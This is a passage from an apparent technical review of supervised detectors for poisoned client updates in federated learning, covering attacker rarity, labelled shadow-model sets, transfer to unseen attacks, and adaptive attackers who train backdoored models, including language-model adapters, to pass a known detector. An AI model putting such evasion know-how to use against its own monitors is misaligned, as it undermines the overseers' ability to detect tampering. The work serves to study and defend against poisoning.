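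Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, compared the main software platforms and concluded that more than half of the industrial ones don't use secure aggregation. In their table, five of the nine don't. However, two of those five are only simulators, and the other three offer homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add up updates without reading them. So every industrial platform in the table that is meant for real deployment has some way of hiding individual updates, though the table doesn't show how many operators use it.

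### How rare are attackers?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that in a large federation of phones or similar devices, an attacker could realistically control at most 0.1% of the clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The second figure is lower because model poisoning requires breaking into the device. Most earlier studies of untargeted attacks assumed that the attacker controlled 20–50% of the clients.

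Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated these ceilings from surveys and expert discussions, and supported them with an argument about cost. Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker who wanted 25% of the clients would need 250 million devices. At their price of roughly $25 per device, that comes to more than $6 billion. Even 0.01% would mean 100,000 devices and $2.5 million. The attacker would then have to evade anti-malware services and pay engineers to keep up with changes to the app. Someone with that many compromised phones could make money more directly by stealing passwords or committing advertising fraud.

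The argument is convincing for Gboard but weaker for small federations, where ten devices may be 1% of the clients, and for attackers who aren't after money. For federations of banks or hospitals, which have at most about a hundred members, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue instead that the clients are bound by contract and run professionally maintained software. The operator of such a federation could perhaps audit a suspicious member and get a trustworthy label, but it would hardly ever have a malicious example to label.

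Chen and colleagues also think that most experiments use too many attackers, but they consider 1–10% realistic. They took this range from earlier attack studies and didn't measure it either. The two groups' figures differ by a factor of 10 to 1,000, depending on which are compared.

Sibai's training set has 4,145 malicious models. To collect that many from a live system, an operator would have to correctly label about 41,000 updates if 10% were malicious, 4.1 million if 0.1% were, and 41 million if 0.01% were.

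Rare attackers can still do damage. In Shejwalkar and colleagues' experiments with plain averaging, model poisoning by 0.01% of the clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST from 83.4% to 73.4%. Simply limiting the length of updates prevented most such losses, but they tested only untargeted attacks, not backdoors.

The rarity of attackers also changes how an operator should read a trained detector's output. If a share $\pi$ of the training examples is malicious, and a share $\pi'$ of the real updates is, then a probability $p$ from a well-calibrated detector corresponds to a real probability $p'$, where

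$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)} .$$

In Sibai's training set, 42% of the models are malicious. Suppose a detector trained on such a set gives an update a 90% probability of being malicious. If only 0.1% of real updates are malicious, and nothing else differs from training, the correct probability is about 1.2%. An operator who knew the true share of malicious updates could correct for this by raising the threshold, but nobody has measured that share.

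### The data that the server must hold

A defender that makes its own example models needs suitable training data. Quan and colleagues' server holds 5% of the original training set, which for CIFAR-10 is 2,500 of the 50,000 images. If the other 47,500 were divided equally among 100 clients, each client would have 475, and the server would have more than five times as many images as any client.

In a benchmark, the server can set aside part of a public dataset, but in a real system it would have to obtain the data. For a keyboard with a billion users, 5% of the data would mean collecting the typing of 50 million people, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

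The server may need much less data than that. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD with only 2% of the data, and found that 128 clean and 128 poisoned models gave good results on patch triggers in MNIST and CIFAR-10, though more models helped. So getting enough data may be less of an obstacle than getting data that matches the clients' data.

Suppose a server trains clean and poisoned shadow models on newspaper text, while its clients write text messages. The labels will be correct, and the detector may separate the two groups of shadow models perfectly. But honest clients' updates will differ from both groups, and the detector's training gives it no basis for classifying them as clean or malicious.

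Data from volunteers would match better if the volunteers resemble the other users. The server could then train one shadow model per volunteer, which would preserve some of the natural variation between people.

### How Sibai's set was made

Götz and colleagues simulated federations of 11 benign and 9 malicious clients. According to the *Supplementary Material for Sibai*, all the malicious clients in a federation used the same attack, which was one of five. Each federation had its own random seed and data split.

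The federations in the set differ in more than the attack used. The share of poisoned data in a malicious client's training set ranges from 2% to 90%. In some federations, all the clients have similar data. In others, each client's data is skewed towards one class, at one of three levels. In nearly three federations out of ten, the attackers also trained their models to stay close to the global one. The clients in all of those federations had similar data, so Sibai had no training examples of attackers who disguised their models this way among clients with skewed data.

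The supplement gives totals of 520 federations, 5,720 benign models and 4,145 malicious ones. The rows of its breakdown add up to 526, 5,786 and 4,144, so the first two totals are off by about 1%. The table below uses the figures from the rows.

| Attack | Malicious models trained | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flipping | 810 | 810 | 0% |
| Semantic feature | 909 | 864 | 5% |
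| Blended pattern | 1,080 | 1,002 | 7% |
| Pixel patch | 828 | 681 | 18% |
| Edge-case inputs | 1,107 | 787 | 29% |

Götz and colleagues removed every malicious model whose backdoor worked on fewer than 45% of the triggered inputs. They measured this rate on each client's model before averaging.

Training took 23 hours and 40 minutes. According to the supplement, each pass through the training data lasted about half an hour, so about 47 passes would fill that time and leave none for simulating the federations. The total time needed for a new set was therefore probably longer. Götz and colleagues consider the training time acceptable because the operator does the training only once, before the federation starts.

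### What the 45% filter does to the labels

With the filter, a model is labelled "malicious" only if the client trained on poisoned data and the backdoor worked, rather than for the training alone. Götz and colleagues use the filter because a model with a failed backdoor doesn't show the typical signs of poisoning and is unlikely to do harm once the server averages it with the others.

The first reason is a good one, because a poisoned client whose backdoor failed may have a model almost identical to an honest client's, and labelling it malicious teaches the classifier to look for a difference that isn't there. The filter removed about an eighth of the malicious models. Sibai's training draws malicious models at random, so without the filter about one comparison in eight would have involved a model with a weak or failed backdoor.

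The second reason holds better for a single round than for a whole training run. A backdoor that works on 40% of triggered inputs after one round may become stronger if malicious clients keep training it. The server would want to catch such an update early, but the filter removes all examples of it from the classifier's training data. Götz and colleagues discarded these models rather than relabelling them as benign, so training doesn't determine how Sibai will classify them.

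The filter also affected the attacks unequally, removing the most models where the poisoning was mildest. It kept only 13 of the 45 models from edge-case attacks with 8% poisoned data and evenly distributed clients. Random label flipping has no trigger, so there is no backdoor success to measure, and Götz and colleagues kept all of those models, even those with only 20% of the labels flipped. The finished set therefore counts every client that randomly flipped labels as malicious, but a backdoor client only if its attack succeeded.

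The filtering didn't directly inflate Sibai's reported scores, because Götz and colleagues tested Sibai in new federations and not on a filtered test set. But an operator couldn't filter a set of real updates this way, because that would require knowing each attacker's trigger.

### Borrowing finished models

A defender could avoid the simulations by using models that others have already trained and labelled. One possible source is TrojAI, a leaderboard for backdoor detectors that tests how well they tell clean models from poisoned ones. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner et al., 2025) notes that most of TrojAI's poisoned models have patch triggers and none has a semantic backdoor. A classifier trained on them would therefore learn mainly to detect patch triggers.

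Berta and colleagues made their own collection of models to fill this gap. They imagine a consumer-protection authority that secretly orders a model from a company offering machine-learning training, to find out whether the company plants backdoors. The authority chooses the data and the training procedure, so it can train its own clean and poisoned versions for comparison.

Their standard pool has 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. To poison a model, they picked a class at random and added pictures unrelated to the task under that label. For one CIFAR-10 model, they labelled pictures of fruit and vegetables "horse". The authority computes the suspect model's distance from each clean model, takes the median, and compares it with a threshold fitted to the labelled pool.

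Berta and colleagues measured performance as the share of poisoned models caught minus the share of clean models wrongly flagged, so 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Several versions of their method scored 1.00 on CIFAR-10 models trained to resist small, deliberate changes to the input. On a harder test, in which some attackers tried to disguise the backdoor, the score was 0.68 with a pool of 28 models and 0.72 with a pool of 180.

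Their method needs few examples because it uses the labels only to set one threshold, whereas a meta-classifier has many parameters to fit. Universal Litmus Patterns (ULP), a meta-classifier trained on the same 180 models, scored 0.28. The comparison isn't quite fair to ULP, which normally trains on more than 1,000 models and assumes that the attacker uses a trigger from its training set. But it suggests that a small public pool is more useful for setting a threshold than for training a classifier.

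Even a small pool isn't cheap. Berta and colleagues estimate that theirs costs about a hundred times as much as training a single model.

### Why a finished model is a poor stand-in for an update

Both collections contain finished models, which usually start from random parameters. Clients in a federation all start from the same global model.

Clients' parameters can be compared one by one because the clients start from the same global model. Two models trained from different random values may compute the same function with their neurons in a different order, so parameter 500 in one may not correspond to parameter 500 in the other. A public collection also doesn't include the global model that a client would have received, so the defender can't compute an update from it. Such models can still help train a detector that uses model outputs, as MNTD does, but not one that measures distances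 from the global model, as Sibai does.

The labels also differ in meaning, because a collection of finished models records whether each model contains a backdoor, while a federated server needs to detect whether a client tried to plant one. Suppose an attacker succeeds in round 10 and the backdoor is still there in round 11. Every honest client then receives a backdoored model and probably returns one. A detector trained on finished models could correctly flag all of these models, but the server would be wrong to treat the clients as attackers.

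The clean models in Berta and colleagues' pool are also much more alike than honest clients' models are, because they share one dataset and one training recipe and differ only in their random seeds. Berta and colleagues warn that their method could wrongly flag a provider that had trained for fewer passes than agreed. Training for fewer passes is normal in a federation of phones, and Chen and colleagues simulate this by having slower devices train less. A threshold fitted to the pool could therefore flag honest clients whose phones are slow.

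### When the server has to rebuild the set

Changing the architecture affects parameter-based detectors most. Quan and colleagues' classifier takes the values of one convolutional layer as its input, so it can't accept a model in which that layer has a different size. MNTD needs only the model's outputs, but a different number of classes would change the length of its input. In both cases the defender has to train new shadow models.

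Changes in how the clients train are harder to notice, because the detector still produces scores. If the operator doubles the number of local passes, honest updates will probably become larger, and a detector that has learned to treat large updates as suspicious may start to reject them. A new learning rate or a large group of new clients, such as the first users of a keyboard in another language, could have a similar effect.

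The global model also changes every round. Updates tend to shrink as training converges, so a labelled set made only from early rounds may not suit later ones. Quan and colleagues' detector lost little performance over 100 rounds, which suggests that an operator needn't rebuild the set every round. That may not hold for a system that trains for years on changing data, which they didn't test.

Updating the detector for a new kind of attack takes less work, because the defender can keep its clean models, add poisoned ones made with the new attack, and retrain. Quan and colleagues count this as an advantage of their approach.

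The authority in Berta and colleagues' work can reuse its thresholds as long as its test task stays secret, because it controls everything about the training except whether the company cheats. A federated operator also chooses the architecture and the training recipe, but it doesn't control the clients' data. It could check whether its labelled set is still valid by monitoring how many clients the detector flags. A sudden rise could mean either an attack or an outdated set, and the operator would have to investigate to find out which.

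### Do synthetic examples suffice?

Supporters of supervised detection can point to MNTD, which worked even though its shadow models were not close copies of the models it inspected. Quan and colleagues argue that since attacks are published, a defender might as well use them. Simulation also provides labels that are certain, at least about what each client did, and lets the defender generate as many malicious examples as their computing resources allow.

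Critics can answer that a defender who makes the examples also decides what an attack looks like. Xu and colleagues had to choose a range of patch sizes, and Götz and colleagues chose five attacks and a cut-off for success. Berta and colleagues admit that their experiments couldn't cover the open-ended range of pictures an attacker could use for a semantic backdoor.

The benign models in the set also depend on guesses. In Sibai's simulations, each client's data favour one class by one of a few fixed amounts. Real clients differ in many other ways, such as their cameras, handwriting and how carefully they label things. If the simulated clients are too similar, the detector will produce more false alarms in use than in testing, and adding more attack examples won't fix that.

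The tests of Sibai and of Quan and colleagues' detector support using synthetic examples for known attacks when the federation is built from the same datasets as the training examples. They don't check the guesses about honest clients, because the same designers simulated the clients for both training and testing. An operator that can see individual updates could check these guesses fairly easily by running the detector without letting it reject any clients. If attackers are as rare as Shejwalkar and colleagues believe, nearly every flag would be a false alarm, so the operator could estimate the number of false alarms by counting flags, without labelling any updates.

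The guesses about attackers are harder to check in this way, since the operator may never see a real attack. Xu and colleagues concede that their random triggers don't cover every kind of backdoor, but say a defender can extend the range when a new kind appears. Until the defender does so, the detector has to recognise the new attack by its similarity to the old ones.

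## Do supervised detectors recognise kinds of attack they were not trained on?

An attacker can depart from a detector's training examples a little or a lot. One who replaces a square patch with a heart-shaped one poses a much easier problem than one who gives up on backdoors and tries to ruin the model's accuracy. Papers call both of these "unseen" or "unforeseen", so a claim that a detector generalises means little until one knows what changed between training and testing. There are four kinds of change, roughly from small to large:

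- The trigger changes, but the attacker plants it in the same way.
- The attacker makes the poisoned model by a new method, such as altering a finished model instead of poisoning its training data.
- The goal changes, for example from a backdoor to an untargeted attack.
- The clients' data or the model's architecture changes.

If only the attack is new, the detector scores honest models as it did before, so at a fixed threshold it may catch a smaller share of attackers, but its false positive rate stays the same. New data or a new architecture also changes the honest models, so the false positive rate can rise as well.

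Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) analysed 183 papers on backdoor defences and concluded that differences in evaluation methods hinder fair comparison. The loose use of "unseen" can only make comparison harder.

### A new trigger

Quan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their detector removes malicious updates "even from unforeseen attacks". To test this on MNIST, they used three triggers: a watermark patch, random patterns in the corners of the image, and a blended pattern. They trained a detector on each trigger and tested it on all three. The AUC was 0.99 to 1.00 on the trigger used in training and 0.96 to 0.98 on the other two.

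The loss is small but measurable. If the test had the same 1,600 malicious–honest pairs as the main experiment, the detector would have put about 11 of them in the wrong order with a familiar trigger and about 53 with a new one. (The printed AUCs have only two decimals, so these counts are rough.)

This test changed only the trigger, so it is much narrower than "unforeseen attacks" suggests. The attackers still planted a backdoor by training the same network on stamped images from the same dataset. They also stamped all of their images, and an attacker who stamps only a twentieth of them may leave a much fainter trace. The paper's main experiments also changed only the trigger.

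In 2019, Xu and colleagues tested MNTD, the meta-classifier that classifies finished models by their outputs on tuned queries, on a wider range of new attacks. The triggers used in training were either patches of at most 5×5 pixels or patterns over the whole image. The new triggers had five other shapes, filled with random pixel values. The table gives the AUC on these shapes and on three other attacks absent from training, with the trained patches in the top row for comparison. "Clean-only" is the version of MNTD trained only on clean models, and Xu and colleagues didn't test it on the new shapes.

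| Attack | MNIST, trained on both | MNIST, clean-only | CIFAR-10, trained on both | CIFAR-10, clean-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small patch (in training) | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Apple shape | 0.97 | – | 0.89 | – |
| Four corners | 0.99 | – | 0.93 | – |
| Diagonal | 1.00 | – | 0.98 | – |
| Heart shape | 0.99 | – | 0.94 | – |
| Watermark | 1.00 | – | 0.97 | – |
| Parameter attack | 1.00 | 0.50 or less | 0.99 | 0.50 or less |
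| Latent attack | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.50 or less |
| All-to-all backdoor | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

On CIFAR-10, MNTD scored higher on four of the five new trigger shapes than on the patches it had trained on, so a new attack isn't necessarily harder to detect. The new shapes cover more pixels than a small patch, which probably gives MNTD's queries a better chance of setting off part of the backdoor.

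The new shapes are also more like the training triggers than they look. A heart is just another mask in the formula that generates MNTD's training triggers, and the detector had already seen both smaller patches and larger, whole-image patterns. Xu and colleagues didn't test a semantic backdoor, which would be more demanding because its trigger is already in the scene and has no mask.

Language models allow larger changes of trigger. Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, studied backdoors in adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that specialise a large language model for a task while leaving the model itself unchanged. In a widely used method called LoRA, the adapter for a weight matrix $W_0$ is the product of two thin matrices, so the adapted layer computes with

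$$W = W_0 + BA .$$

An adapter is therefore a difference from a shared starting model, like a client update. Sun and colleagues studied finished adapters that people download from sites such as Hugging Face, but clients in a federation that fine-tunes a language model could send adapters too.

Sun and colleagues built PADBench, a public collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters. It covers several base models, five fine-tuning methods, and tasks ranging from classifying film reviews to answering questions. Their detector, PEFTGuard, is a meta-classifier that reads the adapters' weights and needs no test inputs. They report that its detection accuracy is close to 100% in most cases, and that it recognises attacks absent from its training without being retrained.

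Of the four text attacks in the collection, one inserts a fixed sentence, one inserts rare words, and two rewrite the text, either with a particular grammatical structure or in a particular style. The rewriting attacks have no fixed wording, so a detector that transfers to them from an inserted sentence has generalised further than one that transfers from a watermark to a corner pattern.

But Sun and colleagues assume that the attacker always poisons the fine-tuning data, so these tests change little besides the trigger. They also made all the adapters themselves. If their clean and poisoned adapters differ accidentally, for example in how varied the training answers were, that difference would carry over from one attack to the next and look like successful transfer. Testing on adapters that someone else had poisoned would rule this out.

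### A new way of making the poisoned model

MNTD's shadow models get their backdoors from poisoned training data. Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on two attacks that work differently. In the parameter attack, the attacker has a finished model but not its training data. The attacker computes a trigger that the model already reacts to strongly, reconstructs some inputs from the model, adds the trigger to them and retrains the model on the result. In the latent attack, the attacker publishes a model whose backdoor stays inactive until a user fine-tunes the model. The researchers ran MNTD on these models after fine-tuning.

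MNTD recognised both the latent attack and the parameter attack, with an AUC of at least 0.93. The version trained only on clean models did no better than guessing in three of the four tests, so MNTD evidently learned something from the poisoned examples that also applied to attacks it wasn't trained on. Neural Cleanse, an older detector, scored 0.84 and 0.95 on the latent attack but was close to guessing, or worse, on the parameter attack.

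The latent attack is a particularly fair test of MNTD because other researchers published it after Xu and colleagues first proposed MNTD. Designers who pick their own held-out attacks know those attacks while building the detector, and can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it handles them.

However, both attacks produce a familiar result, a model that responds to a patch four to eight pixels wide because the attacker trained it on inputs with that patch. MNTD uses only a model's outputs, so how the attacker introduced this response may not matter much. The same change of method could be much harder for a detector that uses parameters to handle.

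A comparable test for a federated server would be to train a detector on ordinary scaled backdoors and then try it on different kinds of attack. One candidate is Neurotoxin, which hides the backdoor in parameters that honest training barely changes. Another is the attack by Subramanian and colleagues, which concentrates the backdoor in a few layers. Quan and colleagues varied the trigger, the scaling factor and the number of attackers. Beyond those variations, they tested only an attacker who shaped the update to pass their detector.

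### A new goal

All of MNTD's training backdoors had a single target label. The last row of the table shows its results on an all-to-all backdoor, in which the trigger makes the model move every answer up by one class, so a 3 with the trigger becomes a 4 and a 9 becomes a 0. MNTD detected this backdoor with an AUC of at least 0.98 in models for digits, photographs and electricity use. Xu and colleagues also tried to plant it in models for spoken commands and film reviews, but the attack rarely worked there.

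Labels helped much more on some of these tasks than on others. On photographs, the detector's AUC was 0.99 when it was trained with examples of poisoned models and 0.70 when it was trained without them. On electricity use, the AUC was almost exactly 1.00 either way, so we can't infer from that result what the detector had learned from poisoned models.

An all-to-all backdoor is still a type of backdoor, so a bigger change would be to train a detector only on backdoors and test it on an untargeted attack, or the reverse. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Quan and colleagues did this, and the detector might do poorly. For example, it might have learned that poisoned models are too confident in one class on strange inputs. A client that flips its labels at random will probably return a model that is less confident than an honest client's, so the detector might rate that model as unusually clean.

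Götz and colleagues trained and tested Sibai on the same five attacks: four kinds of backdoor and one untargeted attack, random label flipping. They could have tested whether Sibai recognises new kinds of attack by leaving one of the five out of training, but neither the paper's abstract nor the *Supplementary Material for Sibai* reports such a test. Sibai's near-perfect scores therefore show that it recognises known attacks in new federations, but not how it would treat an attack it was not trained on.

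The missing experiment is to leave out each attack in turn. This would take only five training runs of about a day each and no new shadow models for training. Without label flipping, the training set would still have 3,334 malicious models.

### New data or a new architecture

Xu and colleagues also trained MNTD on shadow models that used a different dataset from the models being checked. The shadow models used USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, for checking MNIST models, and ten roughly matching classes from TinyImageNet, another collection of photographs, for checking CIFAR-10 models. The attacks were of the same kind as in training.

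| Models under inspection | AUC, shadow models from the same dataset | AUC, shadow models from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small patch | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, blended pattern | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, small patch | 0.92 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, blended pattern | 0.95 | 0.94 |

The drop from 0.92 to 0.83 is larger than any of MNTD's drops on new attacks. Unsuitable data may therefore be a bigger problem for a defender than failing to anticipate the trigger.

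Detection also seems to get much worse on architectures the detector was not trained on. Xu and colleagues trained MNTD on cat-versus-dog classifiers built with five of six image architectures and tested it on classifiers built with the sixth. The AUC ranged from 0.81 to 0.90. They don't report how well MNTD does on this task when it has been trained on the architecture being tested, so some of the drop could come from the harder task or the small training set. They describe 64 shadow models for each of five architectures, which makes 320, but give the total as 640.

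Each of the six tests also used only 16 clean and 16 poisoned models, too few to tell whether one architecture was harder than another. A federated server can avoid a mismatch in architecture because it chooses the architecture and can build its shadow models to match.

Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard also works on adapters with ranks and from fine-tuning methods that it didn't see in training. The rank $r$ is the width of the thin matrices $B$ and $A$. For a 4,096 × 4,096 layer and a rank of 8, the two matrices together contain about 65,000 numbers, and doubling the rank doubles that. But their product $BA$ is always the size of the layer, so a detector can compare adapters of different ranks by using their products.

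*SABRE-FL* (Khan, Chandio and Anwar, 2025) provides the clearest federated result on new data. Its clients adapt CLIP, a large model that places images and texts in a common space, with a photograph close to its description. Each client keeps CLIP frozen and trains only a prompt, a short list of vectors placed before the class names, which it sends to the server.

Malicious clients add faint noise to some of their images, optimised so that CLIP places the images near the attacker's target class. Khan and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the embeddings of clean images (the positions CLIP assigns to them) from those of images with such noise, using only images from Caltech-101, a general collection of object photographs. They then used the classifier, without retraining, in federations learning five other datasets, with 25% of the clients malicious. The table shows the attack success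 rate, with the unsupervised FLAME for comparison.

| Dataset | No defence | FLAME | SABRE-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 41.7% | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| Pets | 16.3% | 7.8% | 4.4% |
| Textures | 34.8% | 8.7% | 6.8% |
| Aircraft | 93.9% | 16.4% | 7.6% |
| Food | 20.6% | 3.2% | 1.9% |

SABRE-FL was better than FLAME and three other defences on every dataset, with little effect on accuracy for clean images. Khan and colleagues write elsewhere that the rate stayed under 5% on all datasets, but the figures for textures and aircraft contradict this. The frozen encoder probably explains much of SABRE-FL's success, because it processes images from every dataset in the same way. Client updates have no such fixed reference when the whole model is being trained.

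Khan and colleagues tested their detector on new data but not on a new kind of attack. They optimised the noise in the same way for the training examples and for the attackers, and they claim only that the detector should generalise to new clients that use a noise trigger. Even that claim goes further than their argument supports. Clean and triggered images were separated in their experiments, but the argument assumes only that the trigger moves every image's embedding by at least some minimum distance, which doesn't guarantee separation. If clean images lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line and the trigger moves each by 1, the triggered images lie at 1, 2 and 3, and no classifier can distinguish clean from triggered images at 1 or 2.

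SABRE-FL also differs from the other detectors by inspecting embeddings of the clients' images instead of the prompt. The clients have to send these embeddings to the server, which ordinary federated clients don't do. Each round, the server removes a fixed number of clients, those whose embeddings the classifier scores as most suspicious, so it needs an upper limit on the number of attackers. This avoids carrying a threshold over from Caltech-101, but it means the results show only that the ranking transferred.

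### Why a classifier can miss what it never saw

Let $b(u)$ be the density of honest updates at a point $u$, meaning how common they are there, and $q(u)$ the density of known attacks. If the training set has equal numbers of both, a classifier that minimises cross-entropy approaches

$$p(u) = \frac{q(u)}{q(u)+b(u)}, \qquad \log\frac{p(u)}{1-p(u)} = \log\frac{q(u)}{b(u)} .$$

The classifier thus learns a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common an update is among known attacks than among honest clients. A clean-only detector learns something closer to $b(u)$ alone, which is how common the update is among honest clients, and flags the update when $b(u)$ is small. The two can disagree about an update that is rare among both honest clients and known attacks.

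Suppose two features, $x$ and $y$, describe each update. Honest updates follow a bell curve around (0, 0) with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction, and updates from the known attack follow the same curve around (4, 0). Then

$$\log\frac{q}{b} = \tfrac12\big(x^2+y^2\big) - \tfrac12\big((x-4)^2+y^2\big) = 4x-8 .$$

The terms in $y$ cancel because honest and malicious training updates vary in $y$ in the same way. The classifier therefore uses only $x$ and flags an update if $x$ is above 2.

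| Update | Position | Distance from the honest centre | Classifier's probability that it is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest client | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.03% |
| Honest client with unusual data | (0, 4) | 4 | 0.03% |
| Known attack | (4, 0) | 4 | 99.97% |
| New attack that raises both features | (3, 5) | 5.8 | 98% |
| New attack that raises only $y$ | (0, 6) | 6 | 0.03% |
| New attack that lowers $x$ | (−6, 0) | 6 | practically 0 |

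A detector that measures distance can't separate the unusual honest client from the known attack, since both are 4 away. The classifier separates them easily because it ignores $y$. Ignoring $y$ also makes it accept the new attack at (0, 6), although only about one honest update in 65 million would lie that far out. It classifies the attack at (−6, 0) as honest with even more confidence than it does an ordinary honest client. One rule learned from the training examples can therefore make a classifier both accept unusual honest clients and miss some new attacks.

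A real neural network won't exactly follow this formula where it has no training data. Suppose one rule is "flag if $x$ is above 2" and another is "flag if $x$ is above 2, or if $y$ is above 5 or below −5". Fewer than one training update in a million has such an extreme $y$, so the two rules would almost certainly make identical decisions on a training set of 10,000, and so have the same training loss. But only the second rule flags the attack at (0, 6). Two networks with equally good scores on known attacks could differ in the same way.

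A designer could scatter artificial updates over the regions with no training examples and label them malicious if updates had only two features, but updates with millions of parameters can vary in far too many directions to cover. Some artificial updates would also look like those of honest clients whose data the designer hadn't imagined.

MNTD's results seem to contradict this argument, since the version trained with poisoned examples did better on new attacks than the clean-only version, sometimes by a wide margin. But the argument allows a classifier to catch some new attacks. In the table above, the classifier catches the attack at (3, 5) because it shares a high $x$ with the known attack, and MNTD's new attacks may have shared something with its training attacks in the same way. The example also gives both detectors the same two features, whereas the clean-only version of MNTD had to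 choose its own queries. It probably chose uninformative ones, and an attack can look unusual to a detector only if the detector measures something the attack changes.

### Labelled anomalies outside federated learning

*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022), a study of anomaly detection in general, compared 30 algorithms on 57 datasets. With only 1% of the anomalies labelled, most of the methods that could use labels did better than the best unsupervised method. This strongly supports collecting at least a few malicious examples. But the labelled anomalies came from the same datasets as the test anomalies, so the comparison is like testing a detector on familiar attacks.

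In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) compared detectors trained only on normal data with detectors also trained on labelled anomalies. They measured the share of anomalies each detector caught at the same false positive rate, including kinds of anomaly that were not among the labelled examples. Training on labelled anomalies sometimes increased the share of these new kinds caught and sometimes reduced it, depending on how the labelled anomalies related to the normal data and to the new anomalies.

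Neither study tested client updates, so neither shows how often labels would do harm in a federation. But Ye and colleagues' results mean that a designer can't assume extra malicious examples will do no harm.

### Do different attacks leave a common trace?

Supporters of supervised detection can reply that every backdoor has to make the model react strongly to something that honest training would leave unimportant. If that always changes the model in a similar way, a detector trained on enough different backdoors will learn to recognise the change in new ones.

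A linear classifier shows what this requires. It gives an update $\Delta$ the score

$$s(\Delta) = v\cdot\Delta + c ,$$

where the vector $v$ holds one learned weight for each parameter and $c$ is a constant. Suppose a new attack shifts updates away from honest ones by $\delta$ on average. Its average score is then higher than the honest average by $v\cdot\delta$. The detector can catch the attack if this number is large and positive. If $\delta$ is at right angles to $v$, the average score doesn't change at all, however large the shift.

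*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) applies classifiers of this kind to the weights of whole models. The method first subtracts the weights of a reference model and puts the neurons of different models into a matching order. A federated server would need less preparation because its clients all start from the same global model. Good results with a linear classifier would mean that known backdoors shift the weights in a fairly consistent direction. However, competition organisers usually make the test models in much the same way as the labelled training models they supply, so a high score is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise new attacks.

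The best evidence that different kinds of attack leave a common trace is MNTD's success on the parameter and latent attacks. In that case, the trace was in the outputs of finished models that contained backdoors and had all learned from similar data. It is much less certain that there is also a common trace in the parameters of client updates, or that untargeted attacks share it.

A convincing test would leave a whole family of attacks out of training, such as every attack that adds a pattern, rather than just one patch among several. It would repeat this for each family, counting untargeted attacks as one family. If the common-trace argument is right, detection of the missing family should also improve as more of the other families are added to the training set. If performance depends only on whether the training set included a similar attack, the detector has memorised attacks.

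The test also needs controls for accidental traces. If all the malicious clients in training multiplied their updates by ten, the designer could multiply some honest updates by ten and see whether the detector flags them. Honest clients that trained for longer than usual, or on very few classes, could also be used as controls. The designer should also run a clean-only detector that uses the same features, as in Xu and colleagues' tests. If it catches a new attack equally well, the supervised detector's success on that attack is not evidence of transfer from the labelled attacks.

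Researchers should also report how many new attacks the detector catches at the threshold it would use in practice. Suppose honest updates score between 0 and 0.2, known attacks between 0.8 and 1, and a new attack between 0.3 and 0.4. The AUC for the new attack is 1, but a server with a threshold of 0.5 would accept all of its updates. Xu and colleagues report only the AUC for new attacks. Quan and colleagues also ran their detector inside a federation with a new trigger. The attack success rate stayed near chance, so the threshold evidently still worked for that small change.

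## What happens when the attacker knows the detector?

An adaptive attacker knows how the detector works and shapes the update to pass. The heart-shaped trigger in Xu and colleagues' tests was unfamiliar to MNTD, but it wasn't adaptive because nobody had designed it to get past MNTD.

Suppose a detector catches 990 out of 1,000 new backdoors. An attacker who picks one without knowing the detector has about a 1% chance of getting it through. An attacker with a copy of the detector can test the backdoors in private and always send one of the ten that pass.

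Let $s(\Delta)$ be the detector's score for an update, $\tau$ its threshold, and $H(\Delta)$ how well the update serves the attacker's purpose. An adaptive attacker looks for

$$\max_{\Delta}\ H(\Delta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad s(\Delta) \le \tau .$$

A detector can withstand adaptive attackers only if every update it accepts is nearly harmless. To withstand attacks that are new but not adaptive, it only needs to score most harmful updates above its threshold.

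The earlier two-feature classifier flagged the known attack at (4, 0) because its $x$ was above 2. An attacker who knows this rule can lower $x$ to 1.9 and change $y$ freely. The lower $x$ cuts the classifier's estimated probability of an attack from 99.97% to 40%. This helps the attacker only if the backdoor still works with the lower $x$.

A detector can also fail on familiar attacks that make no attempt to evade it. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, reran MNTD's published code on the kinds of backdoor it was trained to find. On CIFAR-10 models with patch triggers, the AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.50 when the clean test models were trained for eight passes through the data instead of four. MNTD had apparently learned to give high scores to well-trained models, whether or not they contained a backdoor.

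Qiu and colleagues also set the threshold from the shadow models' scores, as a real defender would have to. MNTD then classified only about 50% of the test models correctly, evidently because nearly all of them, clean or backdoored, scored above the threshold. Accidental cues such as training length also help adaptive attackers, because changing how long a model trains is easier than hiding a backdoor.

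### Training against a copy of the detector

Xu and colleagues tested MNTD against an attacker who knows its parameters and its test inputs. The attacker adds MNTD's suspicion score to the training loss, so the model learns to look clean while it learns the backdoor. The attacker can work out how to lower the score with the same calculation that the defender uses to tune the test inputs. These models always evaded MNTD, with almost no loss of accuracy or attack success.

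Xu and colleagues responded with a randomised version. The defender sets the meta-classifier's parameters at random, keeps them fixed, and uses the shadow models only to tune the test inputs. The attacker knows this procedure but not the parameters. In the test, the attacker made its own random meta-classifier and trained a backdoored model to pass it, relying on that model also passing the defender's. The table gives the AUC of the randomised version.

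| Task and trigger | Ordinary attacker | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, local | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| MNIST digits, blended | 1.00 | 0.82 |
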